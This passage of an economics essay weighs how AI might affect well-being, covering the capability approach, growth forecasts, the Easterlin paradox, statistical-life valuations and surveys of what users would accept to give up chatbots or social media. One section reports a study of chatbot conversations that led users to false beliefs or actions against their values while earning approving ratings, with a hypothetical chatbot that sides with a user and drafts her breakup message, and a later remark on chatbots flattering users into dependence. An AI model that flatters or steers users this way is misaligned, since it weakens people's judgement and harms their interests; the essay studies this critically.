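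Members of the public supplied both the list and the weights, which partly answers the objection that experts decide what is good for people. It does less to address adaptive preferences, because a widow who thinks her health is fine may also think she is as independent as a woman can be. People may also describe the life they have rather than the lives open to them, in which case their answers measure functioning rather than capability.

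AI would make some survey answers about independence hard to interpret. A blind man whose phone reads his post to him would probably report, correctly, that he is more independent. A student who can't write an email without a chatbot might give the same answer because the chatbot is always available.

### When people like what weakens their judgement

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* applies the capability approach to AI. It argues that impressive feats of AI distract from what matters, which is the choices people have and can act on. It also examines how AI can strengthen or undermine people's agency, their ability to make those choices for themselves. The Human Development Index, published in the same report, has no component for agency, so it could not measure the loss of agency that the report warns about.

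There is little other evidence. In *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and well-being. More than half were conceptual, and few dealt with people's cognitive capabilities or subjective well-being.

In *Who's in Charge?*, one of the few large studies of real use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. A Claude model filtered out purely technical conversations and rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and the researchers checked its ratings against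 human ratings.

Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. The problem was concentrated in personal matters, with a rate of about 9.5 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and close to zero in those about software. These figures measure the potential for harm, since the researchers could seldom see what users did next.

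In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The pattern held for all three types, though people who rate conversations may not be typical users. It matters for chatbot design because many companies train their models partly on what users prefer.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her partner is manipulating her. It has heard only her side, but it tells her he is and writes a message ending the relationship. She feels understood and gives it a thumbs-up. A measure of her satisfaction at that moment would count the exchange as a benefit, but a capability measure would count it as a loss if it left her less able to judge her own situation or hid a real option, such as repairing the relationship. The measures would then disagree because the chatbot's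 confident agreement both relieved her and weakened her judgement.

The capability approach protects people's freedom to leave a capability unused. A man who lets a chatbot plan his holiday has lost no capability if he could still plan the next one himself. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that deferring to AI isn't always disempowering, and neither is losing a skill people no longer need, such as navigating by the stars. But they define disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities. If someone who wants to save a forest sends officials an AI-written comment that misstates this view, they count it as disempowerment, or in Sen's terms a failed functioning, even though the person could have written an accurate one. By the same definition, a prisoner who sees his situation clearly and acts on his values is not disempowered, yet he has few capabilities. The study examined single conversations,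 so researchers would have to follow the same users over time to find out whether repeated exchanges wear down people's ability to judge for themselves.

Satisfaction ratings sometimes reflected the harm. When users appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that didn't reflect their values, their ratings fell below average. Some said they regretted the message instantly, or that "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations favourably, even though some had lost money or ended relationships. Like the Bengali widows, they were in no position to report the problem, so outsiders have to identify it for them. This is less presumptuous than usual because whether a conspiracy exists is a question of fact, not of how somebody ought to live.

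## How much happier would the growth forecast from AI make people?

To predict life satisfaction from a GDP forecast, one has to assume how much satisfaction extra income brings. Economists disagree widely about how much growth AI will produce, and they have argued since 1974 about whether growth makes a country happier at all.

### How much growth could AI bring?

So far, AI has added to American GDP mainly through spending on AI itself. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because American companies import most of the equipment and imports don't count towards GDP. Share prices have also boomed, which encourages shareholders to spend and brings the estimated total to about 0.6 percent. A fall in the stock market could reverse much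 of this gain.

Lasting growth would have to come from productivity, the amount people produce with a given quantity of work and equipment. Four Federal Reserve economists found that AI's effect on productivity still looked small in mid-2026 (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

Early forecasts of the productivity gains varied widely. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs suggested generative AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent over about ten years. A year later, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because he thought most of the tasks it could affect were low-value or hard to automate reliably. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts his estimate into 0.12 points of extra GDP growth a year, or about 1.2 percent after a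 decade. Also in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 points a year to productivity growth. They used the same formula as Acemoglu, so MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the difference between the two estimates to their assumptions.

These estimates were based on what language models could do in about 2023. Newer systems carry out much longer tasks without help, so recent forecasters ask separately how capable AI will become and what that would do to the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put both questions to economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. The median forecast in every group was US GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with the figure of about 2 percent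 that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run.

The survey also described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.5 percent a year in 2050, with an 80 percent chance of between 1 and 7 percent. AI experts expected 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The economists were cautious partly because electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants take time to build, and the population is ageing.

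The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has kept improving quickly since then, so the 14 percent may be too low. Correcting it wouldn't change the economists' growth forecast much. On these figures, even an economist who became certain of the rapid scenario would raise their forecast only from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run growth forecasts differ mostly because experts disagree about what very capable AI would do to an economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

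People who expect explosive growth think the economists have missed a feedback loop. If AI can do research as well as production, extra output can be invested in more AI, which finds better ways to produce and so raises output again. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can replace human labour broadly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of this decade. There is also a public bet on whether American real GDP per head will climb at least 15 percent above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling reads its terms as odds of four to one against, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

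### Converting income into life satisfaction

If life satisfaction rises in proportion to log income, then

change in life satisfaction = b × ln(new income ÷ old income),

where *b* is the number of points on the 0 to 10 scale that go with one extra unit of log income. Adding one unit takes a 2.7-fold rise in income. A doubling adds 0.69 units, so it raises life satisfaction by 0.69 × b.

The most thorough recent estimates come from *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026), which uses answers to Gallup's ladder question from more than 1.5 million people in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. The margins in the table are twice the standard error, so the true slope probably lies within them.

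| What they compared | b | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| People anywhere in the world | 0.57 | ±0.11 |
| People in the same country and year | 0.45 | ±0.04 |
| The same, with similar age, health, education and so on | 0.40 | ±0.04 |
| Richer and poorer countries | 0.75 | ±0.07 |
| The same country over time, all countries | 0.62 | ±0.21 |
| The same country over time, high-income countries only | 1.21 | ±1.57 |

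The comparisons between people don't prove that money makes people happier, since cheerful people may earn more. When the researchers followed the same people over several years in Britain, Australia and Germany, the slopes were only a quarter to a half as large as in comparisons between people in the same surveys. But they note that a study of Swedish lottery winners, who got their money by chance, found an effect close to the 0.57 in the first row.

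The last row matters most for AI because the survey forecasts are about a rich country's growth over time. That row also has by far the widest margin.

### Does growth make a country happier?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole hadn't become happier as the country grew richer. In its current form, the Easterlin paradox is that richer people and richer countries are happier at any given time, but over the long run countries that grow faster don't gain happiness faster. This is consistent with a country becoming happier for other reasons. Easterlin's explanation is that people compare their incomes with other people's, which rise too.

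Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers made the best-known case against the idea that people care only about how their income compares with their neighbours'. If that were true, rich countries would be no happier than poor ones, even if the rich were happier than the poor within each country. In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2008) found instead that the slope of happiness against income was similar within countries and between them, and that happiness tended to rise as countries' economies grew.

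*The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O’Connor, 2020) defends the paradox with longer records. It compares each country's trend in happiness with its average growth in GDP per head over the same years. Across 54 countries with an average of 28 years of data, the relationship between the two was not statistically significant. The result was the same for 96 countries in the Gallup poll, over about 14 years. The paper also points to China from 1990 to 2015, Japan from 1958 to 1987 and India from 1995 to 2019, where happiness stayed flat or fell during some of the fastest growth on record.

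Both sides accept that rich people are happier than poor people. They disagree partly over how many years of data are needed to measure the effect of growth. Happiness and income fall together in a recession and recover together afterwards, so a recovery can look like a long-term trend in a short series. Easterlin and O'Connor accuse Stevenson and Wolfers of making this mistake in a later paper with Daniel Sacks, which split three decades of European surveys into ten-year periods and left out a round of the World Values Survey that would have lengthened the data. The criticism is fair, but Easterlin and O'Connor's own Gallup result depends on requiring at least 12 years of data from each country. If they accept 10 years, a significant link between growth and happiness appears. They attribute this link to the short-run effect, but a result that changes when the minimum is two years shorter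 isn't strong support for either side.

The result also depends on which countries are included. Many surveys in formerly communist countries began after the economic collapse of the 1990s, so they cover only the recovery. Easterlin and O'Connor leave these countries out of their main test for this good reason, and when they put them back, growth and happiness rise together. But the exclusion removes many of the countries where incomes and happiness rose fastest, which is where an effect of growth would be easiest to detect.

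Part of the disagreement comes from the units. Easterlin and O'Connor illustrate how little growth does by calculating that an extra percentage point of growth a year would take 500 years to raise happiness by one point, using their main Gallup estimate, or 1,000 years using the World Values Survey. But growth of 1 percent is slow, so almost any effect it has takes a long time. Over 500 years it adds about 5 units of log income, so the Gallup estimate implies a *b* of about 0.2, and the World Values Survey estimate implies about 0.1. Their largest estimate, for formerly communist countries, implies 100 years, which they still call small. That is a *b* of about 1, steeper than the slope between rich and poor countries.

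The data can't settle the question for rich countries. Oparina and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of growth on happiness in these countries, which fits Easterlin's view. But their central estimate of 1.21 is higher than Stevenson and Wolfers would need, and its wide margin of error includes both zero and 0.75. The researchers say their estimates for high-income countries are consistent with substantial effects in either direction. The estimate drops to 0.27, again with a wide margin, when they hold constant factors such as healthy life expectancy, freedom, corruption and having someone to rely on. Whether that drop counts against growth depends on how these factors are related to growth. If growth pays for the hospitals that keep people healthy, holding health constant hides one of the ways growth helps. But if honest government produces both growth and happiness, the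 lower figure is the better estimate.

The evidence is clearer for low-income countries, where the slope over time is 0.89 and stays significant with the same things held constant. This contradicts Easterlin and O'Connor, who think the paradox applies to rich and poor countries alike. A slope of zero is therefore hard to defend for low-income countries. Nobody can rule it out for rich countries, though anything from 0.2 to 0.7 is a reasonable working assumption.

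### Do the rich stop gaining?

In 2010, Kahneman and Deaton found that daily feelings stop improving above an income of $75,000 a year. They relied on yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt a lot of enjoyment the day before. In 2021, the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found that average happiness kept rising with log income well beyond $75,000. He had used a phone app to ask roughly 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at that moment, on a continuous scale.

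Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a go-between, and published the result in 2023. They found that happiness levelled off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people, starting at an income of about $100,000. For happier people it kept rising with income, and for the happiest it rose at an increasing rate. The two earlier studies had differed because most people gave cheerful answers to the yes-or-no questions, which therefore measured unhappiness and couldn't distinguish the contented from the delighted. Beyond a certain point, more money does little for people whose misery has another cause, such as a bereavement.

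High earners who gain from AI should become somewhat happier, but the effect on feelings is small. In the joint study, typical happiness differed by only about 5 points on a 100-point scale between people with incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Like the other comparisons between people, the study can't show what happens when everyone's income rises at once.

### Growth without happiness in the United States

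American happiness data have been hard to reconcile with the optimists' view since Easterlin's first paper. Stevenson accepts that happiness stagnated in the late twentieth century while incomes rose. Since the early 1990s, the share of Americans who call themselves "very happy" has fallen and the share who are "not too happy" has grown. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, subtracts the second share from the first. His measure fell from about +20 before the pandemic to about +6 in 2024, according to Fortune's *America got rich and got sad* (2026), and he believes something fundamental has changed. AI can't have caused most of that drop, which came around 2020, before chatbots were in wide use.

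Stevenson attributes this partly to income gains going disproportionately to the rich, whose happiness they raise least, and also cites the rise in loneliness. As evidence for the role of income, she notes that the happiness gap between more and less educated Americans widened along with the income gap, even as two-thirds of the happiness gap between Black and white Americans disappeared.

The economist Carol Graham and three colleagues have examined whether the United States is an outlier, in work that they summarized in Brookings' *The paradox of unhappy growth* (2026). They compared 44 middle- and high-income countries between 2006 and 2024, using Gallup data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *How a close look at the American Dream*, gives some of the American figures:

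- Trust in government fell by 31 percentage points.
- Trust in the courts fell by 24 points.
- The share of people who feel free to choose how they live fell by 19 points.

The underlying paper, *The Paradox of Unhappy Economic Growth*, concludes that the United States turned income gains into well-being less efficiently than the average country, and had some of the worst trends in the world on trust, hope and freedom. Well-being declined in Western countries generally, compared with other regions, so the United States is an extreme case of a Western pattern. The paper also finds that the decline in the West varied between measures, which suggests more than one cause.

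A rough calculation suggests how falls like these could cancel out the gains from growth. In Oparina and colleagues' comparison of countries, a 19-percentage-point difference in the share of people who feel free goes with a difference of about 0.24 points in life satisfaction. A doubling of GDP per head goes with about the same difference, with the same controls. Differences between countries are an imperfect guide to changes within one, so the match shouldn't be taken literally. But the calculation does show that a country can grow, gain something from the growth, and still end up less satisfied.

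### What the forecasts are worth

The table applies the conversion formula to forecasts for ten years of growth. The lowest slope, 0.2, is roughly Easterlin and O'Connor's main Gallup estimate. A slope of 0.4 matches the comparison between similar people in the same country, and 0.7 lies between the slope for countries over time and the slope between rich and poor countries. If *b* were zero, every entry would be zero.

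| Forecast | Rise in income | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 1.2% | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 7% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Growth of 3.5% a year, compared with 2% | 16% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| A doubling of income | 100% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Growth of 30% a year | 1,279% | 0.52 | 1.05 | 1.84 |

(The first three rows show the extra income that AI would bring. The last two show all growth over the decade.)

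In Oparina and colleagues' data, unemployed people score 0.45 points lower on life satisfaction than otherwise similar people with the same income. Even with the highest slope in the table, doubling everyone's income would raise average life satisfaction by only slightly more than that, and the 7 percent gain would raise it by about a tenth as much as doubling would. If AI put one adult in ten out of work, the average would fall by about 0.045 points, cancelling nearly all of the improvement from the 7 percent gain, before counting their lost wages.

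Most mainstream forecasts therefore imply a small rise in life satisfaction, whoever is right about the Easterlin paradox. The dispute over *b* matters much more if growth is explosive, but the formula is also least reliable in that case.

Growth of 30 percent a year for ten years would multiply incomes nearly fourteenfold, raising American income per head from about $74,000 to about $1 million. In the Gallup data, only one person in a thousand has a household income above $372,600, adjusted for household size, so the slopes come almost entirely from people with incomes far below $1 million. The average score in high-income countries is about 6.7. Adding the predicted 1.84 points gives 8.5, higher than any country reports today. A second decade of the same growth would take the average past 10, the top of the scale, so the relationship must flatten at some level of income, but no data show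 at what level.

The slopes also come from a world where countries grew rich slowly. Rich countries differ from poor ones in health, freedom and honest government as well as income, and holding these other differences constant cuts the slope between countries from 0.62 to 0.35. Some of these advantages didn't come from high incomes. Easterlin and O'Connor note that Germany began its social insurance in the 1880s, when its GDP per head was below $4,000 in 2011 dollars. A country that became fourteen times richer in a decade might not have time to build better institutions, and the upheaval could damage the ones it had.

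The money also wouldn't buy the same things. AI might make software, legal advice and factory goods almost free without creating more seafront or giving anyone more time with their grandchildren. Some people in the growth survey doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure after such a change. The formula could also be too pessimistic, since it misses much of the value of things that GDP undercounts, such as a cure for dementia. And it holds only if people survive to enjoy their incomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, expects ordinary GDP growth of about 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone.

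### Who gets the extra income

GDP per head is an average, so putting it into the formula assumes that everyone's income rises by the same percentage. A small example shows how much depends on this. Nine people earn 50 each and a tenth earns 550, which makes a total of 1,000. AI then doubles the total to 2,000. The change in average log income is the average of the ten individual changes. If the richest person takes the whole gain, for instance, nine of the changes are zero and the average is

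ln(1,550 ÷ 550) ÷ 10 = 0.10.

| What happens | Each of the nine earns | The richest earns | Change in average log income | Change in average life satisfaction (b = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's income doubles | 100 | 1,100 | +0.69 | +0.49 |
| The richest takes the whole gain | 50 | 1,550 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| All ten share the gain equally | 150 | 650 | +1.01 | +0.70 |
| The nine also lose a fifth of their pay | 40 | 1,640 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

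GDP is the same in every row. A different *b* would change the size of the effects but not their order. Who gets the money therefore matters more here than whether the slope is 0.2 or 0.7.

The last row is plausible. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies advanced AI, has modelled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income. In the example, a pay cut of just over 11 percent for the nine would cancel the average gain in satisfaction from a doubling of GDP. If Easterlin's explanation is right, average satisfaction would be lower still, because the nine would compare themselves with a much richer neighbour.

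The economists in the growth survey also expect the gains to be concentrated. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast is that the richest tenth of Americans will own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, a level last reached in 1939. Wealth is different from income, but people who own most of the company shares receive most of the profits.

Fairly modest sharing would make a large difference. If the richest person in the example split a tenth of the gain equally among the other nine and kept the rest, each of the nine would earn about 61 instead of 50. Average log income would rise by 0.28 instead of 0.10, and the richest person would still earn more than two and a half times as much as before.

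## Can the benefits that GDP leaves out be given a money value?

Converting a GDP forecast into life satisfaction misses benefits that GDP doesn't count, such as a free chatbot or an extra year of life. Economists have tried to put a money value on these benefits, mostly by looking at people's choices and without asking how happy they are. If someone accepts lower pay for a safer job, or turns down an offer of $50 to give up a service for a month, the choice shows roughly what the safety or the service is worth to them. Economists use "utility" to mean how well off people are by the standard of their own preferences.

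### Adding leisure, equality and long life to consumption

In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) imagine a person who will spend their whole life in one country but doesn't know who they will be there. They might be rich or poor, work long or short hours, and die young or old, with the same odds as the country's residents. France's score, for example, is the percentage of American consumption that would make a random life in the United States as attractive as a random life in France. The table shows the figures for the mid-2000s.

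| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per head (US = 100) | 67 | 100 |
| Consumption per head, including government services (US = 100) | 60 | 100 |
| Life expectancy (years) | 80 | 77 |
| Hours worked a year, per person | 535 | 877 |
| Inequality (standard deviation of log consumption) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Consumption-equivalent welfare (US = 100) | 92 | 100 |

Longer lives, greater equality and more leisure each add roughly 10 points to the French score. In its simplest form, the calculation behind it is

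lifetime utility = life expectancy × (k + ln(average consumption) + value of leisure − ½ × variance of ln(consumption)).

The constant *k* helps set how much a year of life is worth compared with extra consumption. Inequality lowers the total because the imagined person might turn out to be poor, and money matters more to the poor.

The results partly support the use of GDP, since the correlation across countries between this measure and GDP per head is 0.98. But in the 13 countries with the best data, the typical gap between the two is about 35 percent. The correlation is still high because incomes differ so much between countries that a gap of a third barely changes the ranking. Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being* gives Singapore as an extreme case. Its income per head was 117 percent of the American figure, but its welfare was only 57 percent, because Singaporeans worked long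 hours and consumed less than half of what they produced.

An AI boom could make other countries look more like Singapore for a while. Building data centres can raise GDP straight away, but households gain nothing until the data centres produce something they want. The Jones–Klenow measure would leave out this GDP gain until consumption rose.

It would handle job losses badly, though. The measure treats all time outside paid work as leisure or housework, so time spent looking for a job raises the score, even though unemployed people tend to be less satisfied with their lives. If AI caused mass layoffs, the measure would count the time people spent out of work as a benefit.

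The measure also leaves out illness, crime, political freedom and the natural environment. It gives little weight to early death in the poorest countries, because the formula values each year of a very poor life so little that living to 50 instead of 80 hardly changes the result. Jones and Klenow call this extreme. They show that short lives matter far more if one instead calculates how much extra consumption would bring a poor country up to the American level of welfare.

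### How an invention can lower GDP

Jones and Klenow start from real consumption, which is total spending adjusted for prices. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Trammell argues that any measure built on real consumption inherits a serious fault. He and Charles Jones illustrate this fault with an imaginary economy in *When GDP Misleads* (2026).

At first the economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the quantity of music grows by 1 percent a year. People enjoy both, but there is a limit to how much pleasure anyone can get from either in a day. Real GDP growth is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by spending:

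GDP growth = (share spent on food × 5%) + (share spent on quartets × 1%)

As food becomes abundant, people care less about having more of it and spend a growing share of their money on quartet performances. When they spend half on each, GDP grows by 3 percent a year. Eventually they spend almost everything on quartets, and growth falls towards 1 percent. If nobody had invented the quartet, growth would have stayed at 5 percent forever. Over a century, 5 percent growth multiplies output by about 130, while 1 percent growth multiplies it by 2.7. GDP therefore ends up far higher without quartets, even though people are better off with them.

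The example works because the new product grows slowly. Many real inventions, such as computer chips, have grown faster than the rest of the economy. Trammell accepts this, but he argues that a future with more inventions might still show less growth, for instance because more products mean fewer researchers improving each one. He also accepts that GDP is a good guide for comparing countries today, or one country's past with its present. He objects to using it to compare possible futures, which is how people use GDP forecasts for AI. He thinks machines will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, but he gives about even odds that GDP growth will never exceed roughly ten times its current rate.

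Because GDP leaves out some benefits, the usual argument between optimists and sceptics about growth is a weaker guide to whether AI makes people better off. Even if sceptics are right that GDP will grow by only 3 percent a year, AI could still do a lot for people. GDP could also grow quickly without helping people much, if AI produces vast quantities of things they already have enough of.

### Measuring progress by what people pay for safety

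Trammell and Jones suggest looking at the value of a statistical life (VSL) instead. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* gives an example. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000, their VSL is $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000), or $10 million. People value their lives more when those lives are better, so a rising VSL may mean that lives are improving. But it may also rise just because people have become richer and care less about each dollar. The method separates these two causes in five steps.

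1. Suppose a woman expects total utility *W* from the rest of her life, counting death as zero. A small extra risk of death, *r*, costs her r × W.
2. Let *m* be the marginal utility of spending, meaning the utility she would get from one more dollar. Giving up *p* dollars costs her p × m.
3. The most she would pay to avoid the risk is the amount that makes these costs equal, so p × m = r × W. Her VSL is p ÷ r, which therefore equals W ÷ m.
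4. Rearranging gives W = VSL × m. The growth rate of her lifetime utility is the growth rate of her VSL plus the growth rate of *m*.
5. Nobody can observe *m*, but people's saving reveals how fast it changes. A dollar saved at interest rate *i* becomes 1 + i dollars next year. Time preference, written ρ, is the rate at which people discount future utility simply because it comes later. If she is saving the amount that suits her best, spending a dollar now and saving it to spend with interest next year are worth the same to her. That is only true if *m* grows by about ρ − i a year.

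The result is

growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + time preference − interest rate.

A high interest rate lowers the answer because people who spend now, when they could earn so much by saving, must expect an extra dollar to matter less to them later. A big practical advantage of the formula is that it uses dollars that aren't adjusted for inflation. It therefore doesn't need a price index, which is where new products cause the most trouble.

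For the United States, Trammell and Jones assume a time preference rate of 1 percent a year. The other figures in the table are also annual percentages, and small mismatches come from rounding.

| Period | Growth in VSL | Time preference | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 1 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
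| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 1 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| **1940–2024** | **6.0** | **1** | **4.7** | **2.3** |

Growth of 2.3 percent a year for 84 years multiplies lifetime utility by about seven. Another version, which assumes that the value of a statistical life has risen in proportion to income, gives a factor of five. The conventional method, which puts real consumption into a fixed formula such as the logarithmic one, gives a factor of only about two.

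Broken down by period, the estimates show lifetime utility rising almost ninefold by 1980 and then falling by a fifth. It is hard to believe that American lives became almost nine times as good in 40 years and then got worse during the decades that brought statins and the internet. Part of the explanation may be that the figures for the value of a statistical life up to 1980 come from the wages of young men in risky jobs, whereas the 2024 figure, $13.7 million, is the one the Department of Transportation uses for everybody. Trammell worried in an earlier post, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, that not much could be learned from combining the two. That doubt applies equally to the fall since 1980 and to the long-run figure of 2.3 percent, since both depend on combining them.

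The choice of interest rate matters even more. Trammell and Jones use the rate on short-term US government debt, called Treasury bills, plus one percentage point, because investors accept a low return on bills in exchange for safety and easy resale. In the version where VSL rises with income, using the Treasury bill rate alone would make the gain since 1940 almost twelvefold. Adding two points instead of one reduces the gain to about a doubling, and adding three leaves almost no gain. With four points added, Trammell and Jones calculate that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half. That rate is only three points above their baseline, and many Americans pay a far higher rate on credit card debt.

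VSL might also have risen for reasons that have little to do with how good life is. Americans may have become more afraid of death because fewer believed in heaven, or they may have noticed dangers at work that earlier generations underestimated. Trammell treats the result as modest evidence for several explanations, including a large improvement in people's lives. That level of confidence seems right. The quartet example shows convincingly that GDP can mislead, but the formula isn't yet a dependable replacement.

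The formula would be even harder to use during an AI boom. If rapid growth pushed interest rates up to 10 percent, the value of a statistical life (VSL) would have to rise by more than 9 percent a year for the formula to show any improvement. Researchers would need precise annual figures for VSL, which they now estimate from small differences in wages.

### What people would accept to give up AI

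A more direct method is to offer people money to stop using something. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) developed this approach in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*. It is especially useful for free digital services, and it now supplies the data for GDP-B, an extension of GDP that includes the benefits (the "B") of new and free products. In some of the experiments, participants risk losing the service, so they have a reason to answer honestly (Brynjolfsson, 2025).

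In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount forms a demand curve, and the area under it up to $500 is the average payment that users would need.

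| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value to a user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Value to the median user, per month | about $3 | about $11 |
| American users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The annual total is the average monthly value per user multiplied by the number of users and by twelve. An estimate of $97 billion for 2024 drew wide attention in 2025, when Collis and Brynjolfsson published *AI's overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy* in the Wall Street Journal. According to Collis, the estimate used a monthly average of $98 and 82.3 million users, and compared with American revenue of about $7 billion. *What is generative AI worth?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, gives the latest figure, $183 billion for July 2026. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so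 the increase came from new users.

These are large benefits for products that most people use for free. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), an economics blog, calculates that $97 billion was about 0.33 percent of American GDP but warns that the two figures measure different things. GDP also leaves out the consumer surplus from bread, housing and electricity, and if researchers measured that, the surplus from AI would look smaller by comparison.

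The total also depends heavily on a minority of users. Half would give up every chatbot for a month for about the price of a sandwich, but in the March survey 12 percent refused even $500. Counting each of them at $500 contributes $60 to the average of $124.50, which is almost half. The true figure could be higher, because some of them might have held out for $5,000. It could also be lower, because the offer was hypothetical and nobody had to give up chatbots or turn down real money.

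The wording of the question also raises the figure, because people usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about giving up access because users already have it, which is reasonable, but only a quarter of the people surveyed had a paid subscription.

A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, but this may work in AI's favour. The researchers found that valuations were only weakly related to income, so poorer users may be getting more well-being per dollar of surplus. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises a different objection, that people's preferences may be manipulated. If a chatbot flatters someone until they can't bear to be without it, they will demand more money to give it up, and the method will count the increase as a benefit.

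### Facebook users who felt better after leaving

One way to test such valuations is to take the service away and ask people how they are. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They first asked American users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and the median answer was about $100. They then paid a randomly chosen group to stay off Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections and compared them with similar people who stayed on.

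People who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. Their reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. The comparison covered only people who had been willing to leave for about $100 or less, so we can't tell from it how leaving would have affected the keenest users.

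A gain of 0.09 standard deviations is small, but the money values imply a loss. Losing something worth $100 every four weeks is like losing about $1,300 a year. For a person with an income of $74,000, the formula that converts income into life satisfaction (with *b* at 0.4) predicts a fall of about 0.007 points. If the gain that Allcott and colleagues found carried over to a 0 to 10 scale with a standard deviation of 2, it would be a rise of about 0.18 points. The well-being data would then imply that people needed no compensation for leaving, and at the price governments put on a point of life satisfaction, the rise would be worth a sizeable amount of money.

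After the experiment, people who had left Facebook used it less and put a lower value on it. One possible explanation is that they had been opening the app out of habit and had overrated how much they would miss it. But some things become more rewarding with use. A person who drops out of a group chat for a month may find it dull on their return because they have lost the thread. In that case, the lower valuation reflects a real loss rather than a corrected mistake.

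Another explanation is that the well-being questions are too narrow. A woman may find the news depressing and still want to know it, and she may accept feeling slightly worse to see photographs of her grandchildren. Defenders of willingness to pay can reasonably say that her choice reflects all of this, while her answer to a mood question doesn't. This explanation fits the loss of news knowledge, but it can't be complete. If people had understood from the start what Facebook was worth to them, a month without it shouldn't have lowered the value they put on it.

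### Paying for everyone to leave

Some people may use a service only because everybody else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students, using real payments. Active users of TikTok or Instagram were asked to value four weeks without the platform under three conditions: leaving by themselves, leaving when the other participants at their university had also been asked to leave for money, and having all participants' accounts, including their own, deactivated at once.

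| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted for leaving when the others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What students would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

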